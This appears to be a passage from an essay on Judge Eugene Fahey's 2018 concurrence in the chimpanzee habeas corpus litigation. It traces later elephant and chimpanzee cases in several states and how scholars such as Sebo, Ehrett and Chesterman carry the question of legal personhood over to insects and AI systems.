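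Wilson was less convincing when he described a hearing for Happy as almost the smallest step a court could take. If the state's highest court had held that an elephant may use habeas corpus, trial judges across New York would have had to take later petitions for elephants seriously, even though a hearing would not have guaranteed Happy's release or anyone else's.

### Whether a transfer counts as release

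DiFiore argued that asking to move Happy from one confinement to another amounted to admitting that Happy had no right to be at liberty. DiFiore cited *Brown* and *Dawson*, the two prison cases Fahey had discussed, but did not respond to his reading of them.

Rivera answered that the zoo could not release Happy, an elephant, onto the city's streets. She argued that Happy could not live freely in New York because people had taken her from her herd, and that a sanctuary was the most humane remedy left.

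Wilson found better precedents than Fahey's among old custody cases. In 1724 English judges decided that they could transfer ten-year-old Frances Howland to her uncle instead of only setting her free. In 1774 Lord Mansfield acknowledged that the father of six-year-old Anne Bissell had a "natural right" to custody, but the father was bankrupt and had mistreated her mother, so Mansfield sent Anne to a school where both parents could visit. Neither child could have lived without a guardian. The Bissell case also helps explain what makes a private confinement wrongful, since Mansfield relied on what was best for the child instead of on a criminal sentence like the one in *Brown*.

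Wilson cited two slavery cases to show that judges had used the writ against existing law, but these cases support him less well. In *Somerset*, Mansfield said that only positive law could support slavery, and found the slaveholder's justification insufficient. In *Lemmon*, decided in 1860, the Court of Appeals upheld the release of eight people whom a slaveholder had brought through New York, but a New York statute had already made them free. In Happy's case, by contrast, statutes and regulations supported her keepers.

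### A standard, and who should set it

Wilson proposed a hearing at which a judge would weigh the value of Happy's confinement to her, the zoo and society against the value of releasing her. He thought the zoo's interest was slight, since it had decided in 2006 to stop acquiring elephants. DiFiore objected that this was no longer a habeas inquiry, because the judge would be deciding where Happy was better off rather than whether her detention was legal. Wilson replied that judges do this in child custody disputes, and had done it through habeas corpus in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

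The dissenters had more trouble distinguishing farm animals. Wilson argued that domestic animals could not bring a claim like Happy's because domestication implies confinement, and Rivera similarly distinguished elephants from species that people have bred for thousands of years. DiFiore found this arbitrary and was right to press the point. Centuries of breeding don't show that a pig is content in a crate, even if they may explain why a dog is content in a house. A clever, social animal kept in a very small space seems to satisfy both parts of Wilson's inquiry.

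Rivera replied that the majority already had a standard and simply disliked it. Tuitt had listed the abilities that, in her view, sufficed for a right to liberty, including self-awareness, planning, empathy and an understanding of death. The list shows that a court can describe an animal that qualifies, but like Fahey's list of chimpanzee abilities, it doesn't identify which abilities are necessary.

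The dissenters answered an argument that Fahey had not, that the question should be left to legislators. DiFiore herself conceded that courts, not the legislature, "ultimately define the scope" of the writ. Wilson also used against her a case she had cited on the ownership of animals, *Mullaly v. People* (1881). Because society had changed, the same court in that case discarded an old common law rule that stealing a dog was not larceny. Wilson added that a trial judge is well placed to settle factual disputes, such as whether a move would help or harm Happy.

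He was right about that dispute, but the majority worried mainly about how far a right would extend. Legislators can consider zoos, farms and laboratories together and write different rules for each, while a court deciding Happy's case would have heard in detail about one elephant at one zoo.

### Other states

Judges elsewhere have mostly followed the majority's approach. Connecticut's Appellate Court had rejected an elephant petition in 2019, and DiFiore cited that decision to link personhood with duties. She also quoted the court's concern that granting the petition would "upend this state's legal system." The Connecticut judges found no sign that habeas corpus was ever meant for an animal, whatever its "purported autonomous characteristics," in a passage that Ackerman quotes. On that view, evidence like the affidavits Fahey summarised could not change the outcome.

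On January 21, 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Colorado Lawyer's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) lists them as Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. The vote was 6 to 0, according to the ABA Journal. Fahey had wanted judges to stop treating an animal's personhood as the question, but the ABA Journal reports that the court said the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person."

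The court also said, in a passage quoted by ArcaMax, that even if the elephants were persons, the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) had not shown that their confinement was unlawful, because a "broad framework of laws" permits zoos to display animals as this one did. An advocate who accepted Fahey's whole argument would still have to overcome this second ground. The NhRP petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the court had wrongly let the legislature limit a common law writ.

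The duties test received its strongest support in Michigan, in a case about seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. On October 17, 2025, Judge Ackerman wrote for a unanimous panel of the state's Court of Appeals that chimpanzees are not persons eligible for habeas corpus. The panel considered itself bound by nineteenth-century decisions that treated animals as property, but it also explained why it would not change the law even if it were free to. Citing the English jurist William Blackstone, Ackerman described the capacity to give up some natural liberty and obey society's laws as a central aspect of personhood. He also cited Hobbes's view that people cannot make covenants with beasts, and quoted DiFiore's sentence that animals cannot bear duties individually or collectively.

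Ackerman never mentioned Fahey, though he cited the 2017 New York ruling that Fahey had criticised. He did not explain how infants satisfy the test. He also did not object that the NhRP wanted only a transfer, and could hardly have done so, since the Michigan statute he quoted lets a judge commit a prisoner to another person's custody. Christopher Berry, the NhRP's executive director, welcomed one point in *Statement on Michigan Court of Appeals decision*, saying that the panel had properly treated eligibility for the writ as a question for judges.

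The Michigan Supreme Court refused leave to appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* on July 17, 2026, without giving a view on the merits. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. She argued that if a being must be able to accept society's terms to count as a person, then humans who can't make decisions because of "age or infirmity" would not be persons. Fahey had made essentially the same argument at the same stage of a case, but Welch did not cite him. She quoted another New York judge, Barbara Jaffe, who had ruled on Hercules and Leo in 2015. Welch also went further than Fahey by voting to hear the appeal.

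On August 6 the Nonhuman Rights Project asked the Michigan justices to reconsider, warning in its *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) that the Michigan ruling was already being used in other states. Lawyers had cited it in Pennsylvania against elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo, and Hawaii's intermediate appeals court had relied on it in deciding that Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, were not persons. Hiraoka's *Summary Disposition Order* (2026) gave that decision on January 28, with two other judges concurring separately.

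The Hawaii Supreme Court agreed in June to review the case (*Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project (2026) counts it as the third case in which a state supreme court has considered such a petition.

This time Fahey took part himself, supporting the elephants on October 9, 2026, in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026). The brief has sections on his own concurrence, the decision in Happy's case and why Hawaii should change its common law. His 2018 opinion had left open whether elephants might qualify. The justices heard argument on November 9, as Angarone (2026) reported the next day in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*. They had not ruled by November 12, when blooloop published *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026).

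## How writers on animal and AI personhood use the opinion

### What people say Fahey decided

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) lost its motion on May 8, 2018, and the same day issued a statement treating Fahey's concurrence as a success. Choplin (2018), in *New York judge condemns rightlessness of chimpanzees*, correctly reported that the court had not ruled on the merits. Choplin also wrote that Fahey had shown all three appellate courts that ruled against the chimpanzees to be wrong. Fahey did criticise reasoning from all three, but he wrote that he would most likely have voted to affirm the 2017 ruling on its first ground, that the petitions were successive.

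Fahey wrote that relying on a choice between "person" and "thing" amounts to "a refusal to confront a manifest injustice." Choplin instead applies the phrase to the court's failure to take up the NhRP's issues. That reading would have Fahey condemning a decision he had just voted for, when he doubted only the court's earlier refusal, in 2015.

On the opinion's seventh anniversary, Berry (2025), in *The Fahey opinion*, went further, writing that Fahey had "expressed support for chimpanzees' right to liberty" and validated the core of the NhRP's arguments. Fahey did accept the NhRP's objections to the duties test and to the 2017 court's view of transfers. But he left open both parts of the NhRP's main claim, that a chimpanzee is a legal person and that it has a right to liberty. The organisation has good reason to emphasise his opinion, since he was the first judge on a state's highest court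 to agree with it on an important point. Although the concurrence was not binding, Wise gives it its own section in his history of the litigation, as he does each of the three appellate rulings.

Other readers made the opposite mistake. Symons's *A person?*, an item on the bioethics news site BioEdge, reported that Fahey had agreed with a majority ruling that the chimpanzees "should not be recognised as persons by the law." The court made no such ruling. Five judges refused leave to appeal, and Fahey, the only one who gave reasons, wrote that it "may be arguable" that a chimpanzee is not a person. A summary published with an online copy of his opinion wrongly describes him as agreeing with the Appellate Division's decision to deny leave, when he was voting with his own court, the Court of Appeals.

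The philosopher Andrew Fenton, who had helped write the philosophers' brief for the chimpanzees, was more careful. In *Confronting a manifest injustice* (2018), he wrote that Fahey suggested the chimpanzees "might" have a right to liberty, and in another passage that Fahey "seems to think so."

That second reading has better support than the sympathetic tone Fenton pointed to. Fahey wrote that to treat a chimpanzee as having no right to liberty is to regard it as a thing, and he ended by writing that a chimpanzee is certainly not merely a thing. Together, these statements imply that it is a mistake to treat a chimpanzee as having no such right. Fahey leaned towards recognizing the right, but he never drew that conclusion himself. He told courts to "consider whether" a chimpanzee has inherent value, and on his last page he still called the right to liberty an "issue."

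### A status between person and thing

Fenton thought Fahey was encouraging "a move to a third category," for beings that are neither persons nor things but have some of the rights of human persons. He considered this much stronger than the philosophers' brief, which had kept the two existing categories and argued that chimpanzees are persons. He was also wary of it, because Quebec and the European Union both describe animals as sentient beings but still let people own and eat them.

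The bioethicist Syd Johnson, who had also worked on the brief, saw the same possibility in The Hastings Center's *Might Chimpanzees Have Legal Rights?* (2018) and raised the same two worries as *Chimpanzee Rights*. One was that animals in the middle category can remain property, as in France, and an owner's power to confine or sell an animal rules out the liberty the NhRP wanted for Tommy and Kiko. The other was that governments might move vulnerable humans, such as infants or people with intellectual disabilities, into the category. Johnson applied Fahey's warning against lowering the status of other intelligent species to the category Fahey seemed to be proposing, which could itself become second-class.

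The French example shows that a new label changes little if no right comes with it. France never tried a middle status that included habeas corpus, so its example doesn't show that such a status would fail. Happy's case is better evidence for Johnson, because Chief Judge DiFiore accepted that animals are not things but still denied Happy the writ.

Cupp and Johnson both fear for vulnerable humans, but Cupp thinks the danger comes from making chimpanzees persons because of their abilities, while Johnson thinks it comes from creating a status below personhood. Their fears are hard to assess because both writers are predicting attitudes over a long period, and neither has an example of a modern animal law harming vulnerable people in this way.

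*Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (Sebo, 2025) describes two legal scholars' proposals for a middle status between person and property. Angela Fernandez argues for treating animals as quasi-property and quasi-persons, and finds it unhelpful to sort them into one or the other. Her objection is close to Fahey's complaint about a "simple either/or proposition." Maneesha Deckha would classify animals as legal beings based on what she calls "beingness," as part of a broader challenge to legal systems built around humans. Both scholars have worked out a status in some detail, whereas Fahey only objected to the existing choice.

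Sebo has doubts about all such proposals. He argues that quasi-persons would in effect be persons if their rights properly reflected their interests, and nonpersons otherwise. It is also hard to say who belongs in the middle category, since a standard for full personhood that excluded every animal would exclude many humans, and one that included every human would include many animals. He would prefer to keep two categories and accept that persons can have very different rights. But his view is tentative, and he thinks campaigns for either personhood or quasi-personhood may help the other.

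If Fahey did have a middle status in mind, Sebo's first argument is a good one against him, because Sebo, like Salmond, counts anything with a legal right as a person.

### Sebo's argument from risk

Sebo, a philosopher at New York University and co-author of *Chimpanzee Rights*, also extends the debate to artificial intelligence. He mentions Fahey in a single sentence of background, describing the concurrence as "supporting the merits" of the NhRP's claims. That description is fair to the parts of the NhRP's argument that Fahey accepted, but it could mislead, because Fahey stressed that the court had not reached the merits, and he did not endorse the claim that chimpanzees are persons.

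Sebo's own argument does not depend on the opinion. He cites the philosopher Evelyn Pluhar when he distinguishes beings that bear duties from beings that hold rights. He cites *Chimpanzee Rights* and a British statute on mental capacity when he discusses humans who have rights without duties.

Sebo starts from the ordinary view that driving drunk is wrong even if the chance of killing someone on a particular trip is only one in a thousand. He thinks the same should hold when people are unsure which beings matter morally, so they owe a being some consideration if there is at least a one in a thousand chance that it matters. How much they owe it depends on the principle they adopt. They would assume that the being matters under a precautionary principle, while under an expected value principle they would multiply how much it would matter by the probability that it does.

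He then turns to legal personhood, for which philosophers and lawyers have proposed four bases: species, social contracts, membership of a community, and capacities such as sentience. Each of the last three has a strict version, which excludes some humans, and a looser version, which can include some nonhumans. Sebo gives species a 1 in 4 chance of being the correct basis, and gives each of the other six versions a 1 in 8 chance. To favour the sceptic, he assumes that insects and AI systems could qualify only under the three looser versions, and that under each of these the chance is only 1 in 8. The overall probability that they count as legal persons is then

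3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 3/64,

or about one in twenty.

Sebo made these numbers up and says they are more sceptical than his own. The result doesn't depend much on them. If the other figures stayed the same, a sceptic would have to lower the last probability from 1 in 8 to below about 1 in 375 to bring the total under 1 in 1,000.

A small chance that a being deserves rights is a reason to take care over how people treat it, but less clearly a reason to declare it a person. Sebo's article describes a milder response. In 2022 the British government brought animals such as octopuses and crabs under its animal sentience law, without making them persons, after a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch had found a realistic possibility in 2021 that they are sentient. Sebo accepts that a status like this might be enough, but he concludes that if the law keeps only two categories, persons and things,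 many insects and future AI systems should count as persons.

Fahey never said how sure a court must be that an animal has the abilities that matter. Sebo answers with a threshold low enough to admit ants. DiFiore had ruled against Happy partly because she feared a far smaller extension. Sebo replies that rights vary with interests, so an ant's rights might be few and weak, and that a court could hear one claim on behalf of billions of insects or chatbots. He thinks that if the law still cannot give all of them what they deserve, the world is tragic, but they are still persons. He admits that his argument has few immediate practical implications, if any.

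### Ehrett's case against AI personhood

John Ehrett opposes personhood for AI and cites Fahey as a warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a paper published by the Institute for Family Studies. Ehrett is a lawyer who served as chief counsel to the US senator Josh Hawley. He thinks AI might become a legal person either through the rights of the companies that make it or through the arguments that the NhRP made for chimpanzees.

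Ehrett quotes Fahey's question about an animal that "thinks and plans and appreciates life," but his text identifies Fahey only as a jurist on New York's highest court. Ehrett finds the same humanitarian tone in a 2024 essay by Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, who asked whether people could keep treating an AI system as property if it persuaded a court that it was unhappy. He points out that language models already appear to have several of the abilities the NhRP listed for chimpanzees, including communication and a sense of self. He expects the argument to have far more money behind it next time, because AI companies could fund it.

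Ehrett describes the concurrence more accurately than Berry or Symons, since he presents Fahey as raising a question. He argues that nobody knows how an AI system could bear duties. He asks whether deleting a model would count as a death penalty or retraining it as a sentence, and whether the responsible party would be the chatbot or the model behind it, which may be running in many data centres at once. These are reasonable doubts about whether AI could be held responsible. But Ehrett does not mention Fahey's point about infants, that a being can have rights without being responsible for anything, which is the part of the opinion that causes the most trouble for his own position.

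In his conclusion, he answers with Cupp's argument about the human community, so his case has the same strengths and weaknesses as Cupp's case against the chimpanzees. He also shares Cupp's fear that people with intellectual disabilities would lose standing if the law tied personhood to cognitive performance.

### Similar arguments from other sources

In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the law professor Simon Chesterman recounts the litigation over Tommy and Kiko but cites only the 2014 ruling, not Fahey's concurrence. He notes the objection, which Fahey also raised, that infants and comatose people are persons without duties, but he credits it to a 2019 book by Randall Abate.

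Chesterman distinguishes instrumental reasons for making something a legal person, such as the convenience of letting companies own property, from inherent reasons, which concern what the thing itself deserves. He thinks neither kind justifies personhood for AI at present. He would not grant it on inherent grounds until a machine "demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation" and can explain why it acts as it does. An infant meets only the first of these conditions, so his test is open to the same objection he reports against the duties test. He could reply that newcomers must meet a higher standard than humans, but he would need to argue for that separately.

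In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) ask which legal status for AI would keep the law consistent. They separate fictional persons, such as companies, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings. Lawmakers create fictional persons and can change their rights or dissolve them as policy requires, but they recognise non-fictional persons because of what those beings already are. Alexander, Simon and Pinard would leave current AI systems as objects, but they tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for some future systems that closely resemble humans.

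Fahey's question falls on the non-fictional side of this division because he made the answer depend on the "intrinsic nature" of chimpanzees. Alexander and colleagues disagree with him about the choice between person and thing. They cite Justice Jaffe's 2015 ruling on Hercules and Leo for the rule that there is no legal status between the two, and they expect hybrid statuses to fail. Their main example is slavery, which treated people as persons for some purposes and as objects for others, and ended in war. That history is strong evidence that such a status is intolerable for human beings, who were entitled to full rights all along, but weaker evidence about a chimpanzee, which might need only one or two rights.

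They also equate being an agent with being a legal person, and contrast both with merely having a welfare. The infants Fahey mentions don't fit this scheme, because they are legal persons but not moral agents.

Two books take a broader approach. Gellers (2021), in *Rights for Robots*, compares court cases on animals and the rights of nature from around the world, then applies this comparison to two imagined examples, animal-like companion robots and humanoid sex robots. He notes that animal rights litigation has had little success in the United States but a few wins in Argentina, Colombia and India. Boyle, in *The Line* (2024), considers AI alongside older disputes over who counts as a person, including those about corporations and when life begins and ends. He also covers the court cases over chimpanzees.

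### Which parts of the opinion carry over to AI

Neither Sebo nor Ehrett examines which parts of Fahey's opinion would apply to an AI system, so what follows is inference from the opinion.

If infants have rights without duties, then an inability to bear duties cannot by itself disqualify any being, including an AI system, from having rights. But this argument helps only beings that can be wronged. Nobody in the chimpanzee cases doubted that babies can be wronged, and even Cupp wanted the law to treat animals better. The example of infants doesn't settle the main dispute about AI systems, which is whether they can be wronged.

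AI also raises the possibility of duties without rights. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, which would give them duties but perhaps no rights. Neither infants nor companies provide support for such an arrangement, since infants have rights without duties and companies have both.

Fahey's evidence does not carry over to language models. He considered the primatologists' findings together with chimpanzees' close kinship with humans, and that kinship makes it reasonable to explain similar behaviour by similar experience. When a chimpanzee seems depressed after a death in its group, grief is a plausible explanation. A language model that writes sadly about a death has learned from enormous amounts of human writing about death, so its words are much weaker evidence of grief. If courts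 only checked for the abilities on Fahey's list, such as planning, communication and a sense of humour, a language model might do well, as Ehrett fears. But that test would ignore the biological kinship that gave the list much of its weight as evidence.

It is also hard to say what confines an AI model that runs on many machines, or what would count as releasing it, whereas Tommy could have been moved from his cage to a sanctuary. Ehrett compares such models to fish in an aquarium, because they cannot exist outside their hardware. On his account, the company that owns the hardware would also represent the model, whereas in Tommy's case an outside organisation sued the owner, which is the situation habeas corpus is designed for.

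Fahey's method is easier to apply to AI than his evidence. He asked whether a chimpanzee has one particular right, the right to liberty, and a court could ask whether an AI system has a different one, such as protection from cruelty. A court could use Sebo's account of rights to choose which right to ask about. He points out that it makes no sense to ask whether a mouse has a right to practise journalism, because a mouse has neither the ability nor any interest in doing so. Similarly, a court would have reason to ask Fahey's question about an AI system only if the system had some interest in not being confined.
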